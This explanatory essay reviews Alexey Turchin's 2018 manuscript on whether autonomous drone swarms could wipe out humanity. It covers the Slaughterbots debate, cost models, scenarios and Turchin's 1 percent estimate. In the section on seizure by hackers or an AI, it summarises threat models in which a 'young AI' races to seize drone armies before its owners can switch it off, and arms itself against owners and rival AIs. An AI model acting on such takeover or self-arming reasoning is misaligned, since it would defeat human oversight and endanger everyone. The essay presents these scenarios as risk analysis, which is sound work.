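# Alexey Turchin on whether autonomous drone swarms could wipe out humanity

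## The Slaughterbots film, the dispute over it, and Turchin's paper

In early 2018, Alexey Turchin, an independent researcher who studies how humanity could die out, asked in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* whether swarms of small armed drones could kill everyone on Earth, or nearly everyone. He concluded that drones alone probably could not, and put the chance at about 1 percent. He thought they were much more likely to worsen a wider disaster, especially a world war. The word "slaughterbots" comes from a short film released in November 2017. Turchin wrote his paper just after the film's makers and one of its critics had argued about it in print.

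An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The US Defense Department uses a similar definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states and scholars share it. It is very broad, covering landmines and missile interceptors that have been around for decades. In 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on a wording for *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds that the weapon can attack "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, since wreckage from an intercepted missile can land on a town. The British Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition in 2017, counting a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction".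 Under that definition, the ministry could announce that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons.

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so many drones flying at once, each with its own pilot, are not a swarm in this sense. A slaughterbot is the film's fictional weapon, which is small, cheap, autonomous and built to kill people. People have since used the word more loosely. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, applies it to drones over Ukraine's battlefields in its article *What happens when war gets automated?*, although a human pilot usually steers the most common type of drone there.

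### The film

Diplomats first took up autonomous weapons because they were worried about accidents. According to Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, a UN report warned in 2013 that such weapons might hit civilians by mistake, and Human Rights Watch gave the example of a machine that fires on children holding toy guns. The next year the subject reached the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty forum in Geneva. Russell, who addressed the forum in 2015, came to regard the emphasis on accidents as "a strategic mistake". He was worried about scale, and told Breaking Defense (2019), a defence news site, that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction."

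*Slaughterbots* is an eight-minute film that dramatizes that worry. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released it with Russell on 12 November 2017. Stewart Sugg directed it from a script by Matt Wood, and the production company, Space Digital, added all the drones after filming. In the film, an executive on a stage shows off a palm-sized drone that can find and kill a chosen person, and boasts that a $25 million order would be enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then attack members of Congress and student activists with the drones. Russell appears at the end and says that the drones only combine and shrink existing technologies, and he warns against letting machines choose to kill.

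The makers screened it at the Geneva talks that same month. Russell wanted to replace the *Terminator* picture of killer robots with something more realistic, and to show that a person who can launch one such drone can launch any number. By late December the film had over two million views. In November 2021 the institute published a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*. It shows more attacks on civilians and again calls for the UN to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

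In December 2017, *The Economist* compared the film with American microdrone research. It found that no drones at the time could coordinate as those in the film do, but thought slaughterbots might become feasible in the foreseeable future.

### Scharre and Russell in *IEEE Spectrum*

The sharpest criticism came from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had led the Pentagon working group behind the US directive on autonomy in weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), written for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he called the film good propaganda but a miserable argument for a ban.

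Scharre granted that the technology existed. He objected to what the script built on it. Mind Matters (2018), a news and commentary site, reproduced his list of what has to be true for the plot to work:

- governments mass-produce lethal microdrones as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody has an effective defence against them;
- governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks.

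He described these assumptions as "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He said the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also said defenders would use several layers of protection against drones forcing their way into a building, as they do in the film.

He also thought a ban would be ineffective, because a treaty cannot stop terrorists from building crude robotic weapons at home. He was not sure a ban would even cover the drones in the film, because they pick out particular people and so are fairly discriminate. This is awkward for the campaign, which began from the fear of machines that cannot tell a child from a soldier.

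Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They argued that states may well have a reason to build large drone armies, that small drones are hard to defend against, and that terrorists could get hold of many drones and use them together. They still held that autonomous weapons can become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also argued that Scharre's doubts about a ban did not fit the historical record, and that it was wishful thinking at best to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

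Aguirre explained the key term, "scalable", more fully two years later in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). With guns, tanks and aircraft, the number of deaths grows roughly with the number of people using them. Aguirre defined a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people with very little support. Some autonomous anti-personnel drones would easily qualify, because an attacker could add more drones without adding pilots. He did not put every autonomous weapon in this category, and was less troubled by those aimed at crewed vehicles and military installations. He also noted that he knew of no proposal to ban automated defences on ships.

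Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction by how few people it takes to kill many, without specifying how many must die. A drone could therefore meet his definition long before it threatened a whole country, let alone the species.

Scharre closed the exchange in February 2018 with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, and that such disagreements have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. He expected armed groups to carry out more drone attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, but not on a scale that would justify calling their drones "weapons of mass destruction".

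Scharre's diagnosis seems right. Of the four assumptions he lists, only the one about defences is mainly about engineering, and even that depends on whether people would install the defences in time. The other three are forecasts about governments and terrorists, which nobody could have settled in 2018 by testing drones. The dispute over a ban is partly separate, because someone could agree with Russell that drones will scale and with Scharre that a treaty won't stop them.

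Neither side was arguing about human extinction. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite the January reply for the possibility of a small state killing as many as 100,000 people with a swarm. That would be an atrocity on the scale of Hiroshima, but the world's population in 2018 was about 75,000 times larger than that death toll.

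### Turchin's manuscript

Turchin works at the Science for Life Extension Foundation, and in much of his writing he sorts and grades possible catastrophes. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger arrange AI disasters by how capable the AI is, and argue that a different type dominates at each level. He has also written about islands and submarines as refuges for survivors, and about several pandemics striking at once. A drone attack fits into this work as a disaster that might need only narrow AI, meaning AI that does one kind of task, such as steering a vehicle or recognising a person.

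Turchin is the manuscript's only named author, although he writes "we" in the abstract and "I" in the introduction. He last records visiting a web page on 16 February 2018, but he also cites a preprint from March of that year, so this version dates from March 2018 at the earliest. The manuscript doesn't name a journal, and Maas and colleagues, who cite it five years later, give only a title and a year. It looks like a working draft, partly because its table of drone types has blank cells.

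The manuscript also contains at least one doubtful fact. To show that the danger was already more than fiction, Turchin writes that a swarm of 31 homemade drones had just attacked a Russian military base in Syria and done millions of dollars of damage. Scharre, writing within weeks of the attack, counted 13. That number is probably right, and Turchin seems to have transposed the digits. The word "swarm" is doubtful too, since Scharre mentions this attack but describes swarming as still to come. Turchin's argument doesn't depend on either point, but the likely error is a reason to check the manuscript's other figures before using them.

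Turchin's paper adds a question about quantity. Most writers on autonomous weapons had asked whether using them is lawful or moral, for example whether a machine can respect the laws of war or whether being killed by one offends human dignity. Maas and colleagues also say the debate as a whole paid little attention to how much violence such weapons could enable at the upper limit. Turchin starts from two extremes. The drones on sale in 2018 plainly could not exterminate humanity, while hypothetical machines the size of a speck, which a writer on nanotechnology had described some years earlier, perhaps could. There must be a threshold somewhere between them, and Turchin wants to know how many drones it would take to reach it, how cheap and small they would have to be, and how far they would have to travel.

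### What counts as a global catastrophe

The answer depends a good deal on the kind of risk in question. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of vast loss of life across the world, but there is no agreed threshold. Maas and colleagues cite an influential suggestion by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that 10,000 deaths might not be enough, but 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses would be. Maas and colleagues use a threshold of one million deaths, across several regions of the world, within a period of minutes to several years.

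Turchin's test is much harder to pass. He says that a global catastrophic risk must by definition be able to reach "almost all of the surface of the Earth" and kill effectively there, and his introduction defines a global catastrophe as the death of all or almost all human beings. He isn't quite consistent, because he later also counts a tenfold fall in population, which would leave hundreds of millions alive. Even this looser definition sets a bar thousands of times higher than one million deaths. A drone war that killed two million people on three continents would meet Maas and colleagues' definition but fall far short of Turchin's.

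Even with this lower bar, Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms are unlikely to kill a million people across several regions in the near future, unless political, economic or technological conditions change.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Bostrom distinguishes existential catastrophes from other disasters by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential catastrophe is extreme on both counts, because it affects all or almost all future generations as well as the living. Turchin thinks drone swarms are unlikely to be an existential risk on their own, but he takes seriously the chance that they could help bring down civilisation in a world war, and that the weakened survivors might then die out.

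He reaches this conclusion through the dispute in *IEEE Spectrum*, collecting the objections to the slaughterbot scenario and turning each into a condition that would have to hold before drones became a global danger. His abstract lists four of these conditions. Drones must become extremely cheap, defences must lag behind attack, and the great powers must come to treat swarms as a strategic weapon for use against civilians. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, must also arrive late compared with narrow AI and manufacturing. This last condition comes from the objection that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, will appear before anyone can build the swarms.

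Two of the four conditions, that governments mass-produce the drones and that nobody can stop them, come more or less directly from Scharre's list. The conditions about price and AGI are not on it. Scharre was asking whether terrorists could massacre a crowd or a city, which doesn't require drones to be almost free and doesn't depend much on progress in the rest of AI.

Turchin supports his answer in three ways. He calculates how many drones it would take to kill everyone and what they would cost. He describes situations in which someone might build a drone army and then lose control of it, or use it on everyone. He also extends the 2018 trends in the price, size and range of drones about ten years ahead. His calculation can show that such a weapon is affordable, but not that any government would buy it. His scenarios can be coherent without being likely. His projections are easier to check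 because they have dates. Turchin thought that advances in manufacturing could make it possible to build tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s, and most of that decade has now passed.

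## The calculation: how many drones, at what price

Turchin starts with a deliberately crude model that leaves out defences and the attacker's motives. Each drone kills one person and destroys itself in doing so, so killing everyone takes as many drones as there are people. He puts the world's population at about 10 billion, and he found small camera drones on Alibaba for $30 each. The total cost would be $300 billion, which he considers too much for either terrorists or superpowers.

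The population figure is too high, which inflates the cost. About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018, so the weapon would have cost $228 billion. That is still well above what Turchin thinks any state would pay.

Turchin sets the spending limit at $100 billion because the largest military projects, such as America's new nuclear missile submarines, cost more than that over several years. That allows $10 a drone for 10 billion people, or about $13 using the actual world population. He calls the limit safe, although he says states might spend more in dangerous times. The limit is a guess about politics, and a government that expected to lose a world war might ignore it.

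The model also assumes that every drone works. A more general version is:

**cost = people × price per drone ÷ share of drones that succeed**

A drone succeeds if it kills someone whom no other drone has killed. The share of drones that succeed therefore has to account for breakdowns, misses, defences and drones that never come near anyone. If half the drones fail, the cost doubles. For a given budget, the share that has to succeed is people × price per drone ÷ budget. If that is more than 100 percent, the budget is too small even if every drone succeeds.

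### From $30 to $1.30

Turchin expects mass production to make drones cheaper. He used an online cost calculator, which gave a sevenfold fall in cost for a thousandfold rise in production. Calculators of this kind use Wright's law, named after an engineer who noticed in 1936 that aeroplanes became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in new technologies, defines the "learning rate" as the fall in cost each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

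A thousandfold rise is almost exactly ten doublings. If each doubling takes about 18 percent off the cost, then 82 percent of the cost remains each time, and 0.82 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.14, or one seventh. Turchin applies this to a bulk price of just under $10 and gets about $1.30 a drone. At that price $100 billion buys about 77 billion drones, and most of them can fail:

| Price per drone | Drones for $100 billion | Share that must succeed, 10 billion people | Share that must succeed, 7.6 billion people |
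|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 3.3 billion | 300% (impossible) | 228% (impossible) |
| $10 | 10 billion | 100% | 76% |
| $1.30 | 77 billion | 13% | 10% |

The result depends heavily on the starting price, which Turchin changes partway through. He begins with drones at $30. When he turns to economies of scale, he puts the cheapest drones at $20 retail and supposes that the bulk price is less than half that. If the price fell sevenfold from $30, each drone would cost about $4.30, and roughly a third of them would have to succeed.

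The learning curve also may not hold for a rush order. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) explains that when production grows at a steady exponential rate, Wright's law gives much the same predictions as a rule that costs simply fall with time. Past prices then can't easily show which rule is right. Drones might get cheaper because more are made, or because phone makers keep improving cameras and batteries over the years. If the price falls mostly with time, a government that ordered 77 billion drones at once would pay far more than $1.30 for each.

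### The boom that didn't come

Turchin cites a July 2016 market forecast, Tractica's *Consumer Drone Sales to Increase Tenfold to 67.7 Million Units Annually*, as evidence that production was about to soar. Tractica expected sales to grow from 6.4 million in 2015 to about 67.7 million in 2021, and Turchin adds that they would double every two years. ABI Research's *Consumer Drone Shipments to Exceed 90 Million Units and Generate $4.6 Billion* (2016) forecast that shipments would reach that level in 2025. DroneLife (2017), a trade news site, reported a lower forecast of 29 million for 2021.

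Actual sales were about five million in 2020, according to Maas and colleagues. The data company Statista estimates 8.2 million for 2024 and expects about 9.5 million by 2029, in *Volume of the global drone market from 2018 to 2029*. These firms don't all count the same things. Statista leaves out some toys, and Tractica's figure for 2015 is already higher than the five million for 2020, so the comparison doesn't show that Tractica was off by a factor of exactly thirteen. But the later figures show nothing like a tenfold rise.

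Prices didn't collapse either. Tractica's revenue forecast implied an average of about $74 a drone in 2021. The average in 2024 was around $520, and Statista's *Drone average price worldwide 2018 to 2029* forecasts a drop to only about $500 by 2029. Expensive camera drones raise that average, and cheap toys still exist, but prices across the market are not approaching $1.

Weak sales don't undermine the learning-curve calculation. If the industry has made fewer drones so far, more doublings remain before it reaches 77 billion, and the formula gives an even lower final price. But weak sales do undermine Turchin's timetable of tens of billions of drones in the 2020s. If Tractica had been right and sales had kept doubling every two years after 2021, manufacturers would have sold about 3.5 billion drones by the end of 2029, less than half a drone per person. Annual sales would have reached a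 thousand times the 2021 level only around 2041. So even at Turchin's own growth rate, consumer demand would not have produced enough drones in time, and a state would have had to build the factories on purpose.

Turchin lists ways manufacturing might speed up, including automated factories, 3D printing and factories that help build other factories. A crash programme would still need parts, and Miller, Bresnick and colleagues (2025) warn in *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* that shortages of batteries, motors and sensors can limit how fast manufacturers expand. They also report that the Chinese company DJI has around 90 percent of the world's commercial market for small drones, and that China has restricted exports of some parts.

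### What the price leaves out

The $30 drone is a toy, and Turchin says that such drones fly for about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres, while a global threat would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres. The components he priced for longer flights cost between about €100 and $345 each, several times the price of the toy. The toy's price also doesn't include a computer that can find a person unaided. In 2018 the best self-driving systems drew about 500 watts and weighed kilograms, and Turchin expected a chip-sized version to take at least five to ten years.

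Turchin thinks mass production would make the drones much cheaper, and it probably would. But his conditions require a drone priced like a toy with the range of a small long-distance aircraft, and he never estimates what a machine that meets both would cost.

At 100 grams each, 77 billion drones would weigh 7.7 million tonnes. Someone would have to store them, keep them working and get them within reach of every settlement on Earth. Turchin says that transport would cost more than the drones, but he leaves it out of his $100 billion. If it cost only as much as the drones, that budget would buy half as many at $1.30 each, and the share that had to succeed would double from 10 to 20 percent. Smaller drones would reduce the weight, and Turchin expects them to be cheaper too, but the smallest consumer drone he found weighed 11 grams and cost $40.

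### Whether defence always costs more

Turchin argues that defenders are at a lasting disadvantage. In cybersecurity, he writes, protection costs orders of magnitude more than attack and still isn't fully reliable. He also argues that defenders lag behind new weapons because they react to them. His main example is missile defence, which came decades after the missile and which he calls expensive and ineffective. He allows one exception, the medieval fortress, which was expensive but stayed useful for so long that builders could spread the cost over decades. He expects drone armies to appear within a few years, too soon for defenders to spread their costs that way.

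Turchin concludes that a few thousand people would have first-rate protection, while billions would have none. Killing people in bunkers, warships and defended bases might take hundreds of drones per person, but he estimates that all of them would take about a billion drones, which would add little to the total cost.

Cybersecurity is a poor guide here because an attacker can copy malicious software for almost nothing, whereas every drone costs money, and Turchin's model is based on that cost. Missile defence is not much better as a comparison, because one nuclear warhead can destroy a city and the defence therefore has to be nearly perfect. A drone in this model kills at most one person, so a defence that stopped only half of them would still double the attacker's costs. The budget could cover that at $1.30 a drone but not at $10.

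Some defences might also be very cheap, such as the chicken wire Scharre suggested. Turchin answers that swarms could get through nets by attacking repeatedly. That may work, but every failed attempt uses up a drone and lowers the share that succeed.

A single success share also does not account for the people who are hardest to reach, such as those in Turchin's island and submarine refuges. An attacker with enough drones on average could still fail to cause extinction, because the last survivors would each cost far more to find than other people.

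### Aguirre's $400

Aguirre made a similar calculation in 2020 and reached a much higher price. He assumed $100 a drone and a 50 percent success rate, then doubled the result to allow for delivery, which gives $400 a death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. He compared this with nuclear weapons, which cost billions to develop and tens to hundreds of millions per warhead. A 100-kiloton strike on San Francisco would kill an estimated 200,000 people. He concluded that drones would be just as cost-effective to make and use, and much cheaper to develop.

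At $400 a death, killing everyone in the world would cost about $3 trillion, thirty times Turchin's limit. The two writers don't really disagree, because Aguirre was estimating the cost of an attack on the scale of one city, for which a $100 drone is already cheap. His result is a good reason to worry about massacres, but it is no evidence that anyone could afford to cause human extinction.

A critic in the comments under Aguirre's post thought even $100 was too low. The critic wrote that microdrones at that price flew only about 100 metres, while consumer drones that could fly a kilometre or more cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. The critic also doubted that a non-state group could produce hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones. Aguirre replied that the critic was assuming little progress in attack and a great deal of effort on defence, but he agreed that small states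 were a far greater risk than terrorist groups.

### Maas and colleagues' answer

Maas and colleagues, who discuss both Turchin and Aguirre, cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. If one of these killed the 200,000 people in Aguirre's example, the cost would be about $25 a death for the American bomb and $90 to $265 for the North Korean one, not counting development or the aircraft or missile. All are below $400. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so", but might still attract states that cannot get nuclear material. In the abstract of the chapter's preprint, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke more bluntly call swarms "still uncompetitive".

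Their second argument is about supply. In 2019 the defence publisher Janes estimated that the world's armed forces would buy just over 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Those numbers are far below Turchin's billions. They are less reassuring against the chapter's own threshold of one million deaths, because the civilian industry was already selling five million drones a year, and a fifth of that is a million. Maas and colleagues accept that an attack on that scale could become possible if the whole civilian industry switched to weapons. They also accept that a state facing a rival of similar strength might expand production quickly, and note that the US Navy was discussing in 2020 how to deal with swarms of up to a million drones.

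So their view that swarms are unlikely to kill a million people in the near future depends less on industrial capacity than on what governments choose to build. That view seems fair, since states that want to threaten mass killing already have other ways to do it. But governments' choices could change faster than industrial capacity.

Maas and colleagues think the greater danger from AI is that it could make nuclear war more likely, and they describe six ways this could happen. For instance, governments might let software take part in launch decisions, or AI might speed up a crisis until leaders had too little time to check a warning. Better tracking of missile submarines might tempt one side to strike first. None of this requires building billions of new weapons. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people with weapons that already existed.

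### Where the 1 percent comes from

Turchin doesn't derive his 1 percent estimate from these calculations. He gives it near the end of the paper, after saying that extinction by drones would require a delay in AGI, large stockpiles and an accidental order to attack everyone. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, so readers can't recalculate the 1 percent with different assumptions.

The model does give a price threshold. If delivery were free and no drones failed, $100 billion would buy one for every person in the world at about $13 each. If nine in ten failed, the price would have to be about $1.30. More governments could afford such a weapon if drones were cheaper, but the price is very little evidence of whether any government would want one or would lose control of it.

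## The scenarios: how a drone army could be turned on everyone

Even if a drone army were cheap, someone would still have to build it, spread it across the world and let it attack everybody. Turchin describes eight situations in which part of this might happen, most of them in a paragraph or two. Nearly all of them are reasons why a huge drone army might exist or operate far from home. It is much harder to find a reason why it would kill people on every side, including those who paid for it.

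### Deliberate use

Turchin starts with an arms race, using the nuclear one as evidence. Soviet planners had to assume that only a small part of their arsenal would survive an American first strike and get past missile defences. By Turchin's estimate, they ended up with about 100 times the arsenal needed to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States. He expects states to reason the same way about drones once they treat them as a strategic weapon, and he worries that someone could later launch the surplus by accident at the wrong targets.

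The comparison makes overbuilding believable, but doing unacceptable damage to one country is a much smaller goal than killing everyone. Building a hundred times as many drones as it wanted would give a state one for every person on Earth only if it had originally wanted about 80 million.

Turchin also considers a third world war, which he defines as an all-out war between superpowers for global domination. The winner would need weapons that could attack anywhere and then police the survivors, and he thinks only military robots could do both. He sees a milder version of this need in Afghanistan, where insurgents, foreign armies and drug producers were all active. Outside powers already used drones in remote places there. If more states fail as Syria, Yemen and Libya have, a great power might want robots that can reach almost anywhere.

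The scenario of a war for world domination fills a gap in the argument, because a state fighting one enemy has no reason to send drones to every village on Earth. Such a war could produce an army with global reach and a terrible death toll. But a government that wants to rule the world needs people to rule, so it would still want to stop short of killing everyone.

Drones could also spread without a superpower. Many small states and terrorist groups might each build them for local fights, and Turchin thinks together they could have enough to kill almost everybody. He cites a 2015 suggestion by Tegmark, Russell and Toby Walsh that individual terrorists might one day buy thousands or even millions of killer drones on the black market. Getting one drone for every person alive would take about 8,000 buyers with a million drones each, or about eight million buyers with a thousand each. The buyers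 would also have to divide the world's population among themselves as targets, but most armed groups want to kill particular enemies.

To argue that a society can destroy itself this way, Turchin borrows a "law of techno-humanitarian balance" from the scholar Nazaretian, which holds that people become less aggressive as their weapons become more dangerous. Turchin worries about the exceptions. Some tribes in Vietnam, he writes, almost exterminated each other after they got automatic rifles, because their customs could not change fast enough. This one anecdote about small neighbouring groups is weak support for a claim about the whole world.

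### Errors and stray weapons

If something went wrong, a drone army built for a limited purpose could kill people it was not meant to target. Turchin compares stray drones to landmines, which harm civilians for decades after a war ends but, unlike drones, cannot move or look for new victims. He writes that about half the victims of current wars are civilians, and that most of them live within a few miles of the fighting. He expects stray drones to widen that area.

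A buried mine can stay dangerous for decades because it needs almost no power and hardly moves. Turchin concedes that a drone's mechanical parts are more likely to fail. He also mentions the simple precaution of programming drones to switch off after ten hours or stay inside a set area. Stray drones could make a war much worse for civilians nearby, but they are unlikely to kill people on another continent.

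A mistaken order could do far more harm, because it could reach the whole army at once. Turchin's evidence is the history of nuclear near misses. In their classification of AI risks, Turchin and Denkenberger write that computer mistakes were one of the main causes of these incidents and that only quick human intervention prevented a war. An army that picks its own targets would leave fewer people able to intervene. But a nuclear missile launched by mistake would fly to a target that someone had already chosen, while a drone army would have instructions about whom to attack. To threaten everyone, the mistake would have to launch the drones and also make them stop distinguishing the enemy from everyone else.

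Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a disaster that could happen without anyone giving a wrong order. (Omnicide is the killing of all human beings.) In their scenario, states hand border defence to AI-controlled fleets of tens of millions of drones and write "red lines" into the software, so that a fleet attacks automatically when the other side crosses one. Each response crosses another red line. Leaders who try to back down look weak, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead.

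This is more convincing as a way to start a war than as a way to kill everyone. Fifty million drones that killed one person each would kill about 0.6 percent of the world's population, and Critch and Tsimerman don't explain what would kill the rest.

### Seizure by hackers or by an AI

The motive is easiest to explain if someone steals the army, because a thief may not share its owners' interest in staying alive. Turchin mentions hackers only briefly, but in the classification he wrote with Denkenberger, the two imagine computer viruses with some narrow AI that could trick people into installing them and find security holes. They think such a virus could cause human extinction if it took over billions of highly autonomous robots. But they add that antivirus companies could adapt if these viruses appeared gradually, and that people could switch off the most vulnerable machines.

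Turchin argues more generally that standing robotic armies, meaning large stocks of armed robots already built and ready to receive orders, lower the intelligence an AI would need to kill everyone. An AI starting from nothing would have to design weapons, manufacture them and get them to where people are. With the army in place, he thinks a few lines of code might be enough, and he writes them out as a loop in which the machines find a human, kill the human and repeat.

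The loop is so short because it leaves out the hard parts: the extensive vision and navigation software needed to find a human, and a way past the army's security. Turchin is right that an attacker would not have to develop the software again once a government's engineers had done so. But the attacker would still have to get past the security, and Turchin does not discuss how hard that would be.

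Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, thought it would be very hard. In a 2017 forum post, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, he wrote that military equipment is generally well protected and hard to access. He added that a machine able to reason about its duties would be as suspicious of strange orders as a soldier is. The second point doesn't apply well to Turchin's scenario, because drones with only narrow AI would not reason about their duties.

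The thief could also be an AI. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had assumed that a superintelligence could invent its own weapons, so it would not need to steal drones. Turchin replies that an AI only slightly more capable than people, which he calls "young AI", might not have time, because its owners could switch it off or a rival AI could overtake it. In their classification, he and Denkenberger guess that about 100 teams are trying to build AGI, spread evenly over two years of progress, so the second team would succeed on average about seven days after the first. An AI with a week's lead might well use whatever weapons already existed.

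An AI that armed itself might not choose drones, though. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that almost any AI with worldwide goals would have a reason to arm itself, because it would have to overcome its owners, governments and rival AIs. They also report the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that such an AI would probably seize nuclear weapons or build something small, since a large military build-up would be easy to notice. Drones would add to the danger only if they gave the AI something those other weapons did not.

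### Five objections turned into conditions

Turchin's abstract lists four conditions, but the body of the paper has five, each paired with the objection it would defeat.

| Objection | What would have to be true | In the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Drones are expensive | A basic drone costs less than $10, perhaps less than $1 | Yes, at less than $1 |
| Superintelligence will come first | It comes at least several years after AI as good as a self-driving car's fits inside a drone | Yes, as a delay in AGI |
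| Drones cannot fly far | Their range exceeds 1,000 kilometres | No |
| Defence is easy | Drones can get past defences and outnumber the people they target | Yes |
| Nobody would build such an army and use it on civilians | Production is cheap, and there are intense conflicts, cyberattacks or command errors | Partly, as a military posture that favours swarms able to kill civilians |

The abstract should have kept the condition about range, since Turchin thinks people on the remotest islands might survive because drones could not reach them. Its price condition is also stricter than his calculation supports, as mass production lowered his estimate to $1.30, not below $1.

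The conditions also overlap. Cheap production appears under both the first objection and the last, and an arms race that made governments willing to build drones would also make the drones cheaper. Although Turchin presents all five conditions as necessary, they are not sufficient, because the last covers an attack on large civilian populations, which is much smaller than an attack on everyone.

### What if AI builds the drones?

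The superintelligence condition is the oddest of the five, because it makes slow progress in AI part of the danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect fast progress to bring drone armies closer. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Robots could then replace manual workers, and industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. Turchin's $1.30 drone depends on a thousandfold rise in production, which would take 20 years at the two-year doubling pace he assumed, but five if output doubled every six months.

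MacAskill and Moorhouse list drone swarms among the new weapons this could produce. They calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so someone might build them quickly and in secret. They allow each drone a space of 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres but give its volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32, so their 10 billion drones would need a second hangar. This error hardly affects the argument. It matters more that the drones would still have to get from the hangars to 10 billion people.

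These two views conflict less than they seem. Turchin's scenario requires superintelligence to be delayed, because a superintelligence that arrived first would either be the greater danger or make the drones irrelevant. MacAskill and Moorhouse are thinking of a period when AI does much of the research but people still decide what the factories make. During that period, better AI would help anyone who wanted a drone army.

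Turchin's scenario needs enough time to build the army between the arrival of AI that can build it and the arrival of AI that makes it pointless. Slow progress towards superintelligence would lengthen that period, but fast factories would reduce the time needed, so a long delay isn't strictly necessary. Turchin partly accepts this already, since he counts automated factories and automated engineering among the things that would make drones cheap.

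### Are drones a distraction?

Turchin was also answering people in AI safety who, he says, thought autonomous weapons could not be an existential risk and only distracted from superintelligence. He cites Bogosian's post for this view, but the post doesn't contain it. Bogosian argues against spending effort on a ban, because nobody has shown that robot weapons would increase total casualties. His closest remark to the view Turchin describes is that a superintelligence would have many other tools, including hacking, manipulating people and building its own robots.

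In their chapter on military AI, Turchin and Denkenberger describe what seems to be the same post differently, as a claim that autonomous weapons are less dangerous than human-controlled ones because they are more precise. This is closer to what Bogosian wrote, but still overstates it.

People probably held the view Turchin describes. Aguirre wrote in 2020 that he had a strong impression of scepticism among effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He added that he had never seen the argument set out in detail or in writing. Turchin may have heard it in conversation and cited the closest published source.

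Turchin answers that a drone catastrophe requires simpler technology than superintelligence does, so it could happen first and even prevent superintelligence from existing. If so, someone who cares about humanity's survival should worry about both. That is true, but his own estimates give the sceptics some support. On the risk scale he designed with Denkenberger, uncontrolled AI is a "red" risk, with a 10 to 100 percent chance of causing extinction within a century, at least ten times his estimate for drones.

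Aguirre has a better reply, because it holds even if drones never threaten humanity. He calls the governance of autonomous weapons a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing AGI. In both cases rival states are tempted to race, militaries keep secrets, and people may lose control of systems they don't fully understand. The danger also shifts from incompetence in early versions to competence in later ones. He thought military powers could most easily practise reaching an agreement on these weapons, because most AI researchers oppose an arms race in them and, in 2020, few companies depended on selling them.

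The critic in the comments under Aguirre's post wondered whether the treaty banning landmines had taught anyone anything about AGI, and thought states would find it easier to agree on civilian AI or supercomputers. Aguirre answered that the ban on biological weapons was a better comparison, and that an agreement on something militaries don't care about would be poor practice. An attempt to ban autonomous weapons might also fail. Forecasters answering *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 5 percent chance that the United States would sign a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons before 2031.

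### What the 1 percent means

Turchin puts the chance of extinction through drones alone at 1 percent. He doesn't give a period, although 1 percent in ten years would be far more alarming than 1 percent in a hundred. However, he also calls the risk "orange", which *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) defines as a 0.1 to 10 percent chance of human extinction in the next 100 years. He therefore probably means a century, even though the technical forecasts in the drone paper cover only about the next ten years.

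Orange covers risks from 0.1 to 10 percent. Turchin and Denkenberger made the bands this wide because they think people can estimate most such risks only to the nearest power of ten, at best. So the 1 percent estimate may mean little more than "somewhere in orange". Orange also puts drones in the same band as full-scale nuclear war and above supervolcanoes, which seems high for an army of billions of drones that nobody has built. Orange risks are supposed to call for "Manhattan scale projects", but Turchin suggests only public campaigning and a treaty for drones.

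The five conditions give another way to think about the number, although Turchin doesn't use them this way. If each has a 40 percent chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance that all five are met is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent.

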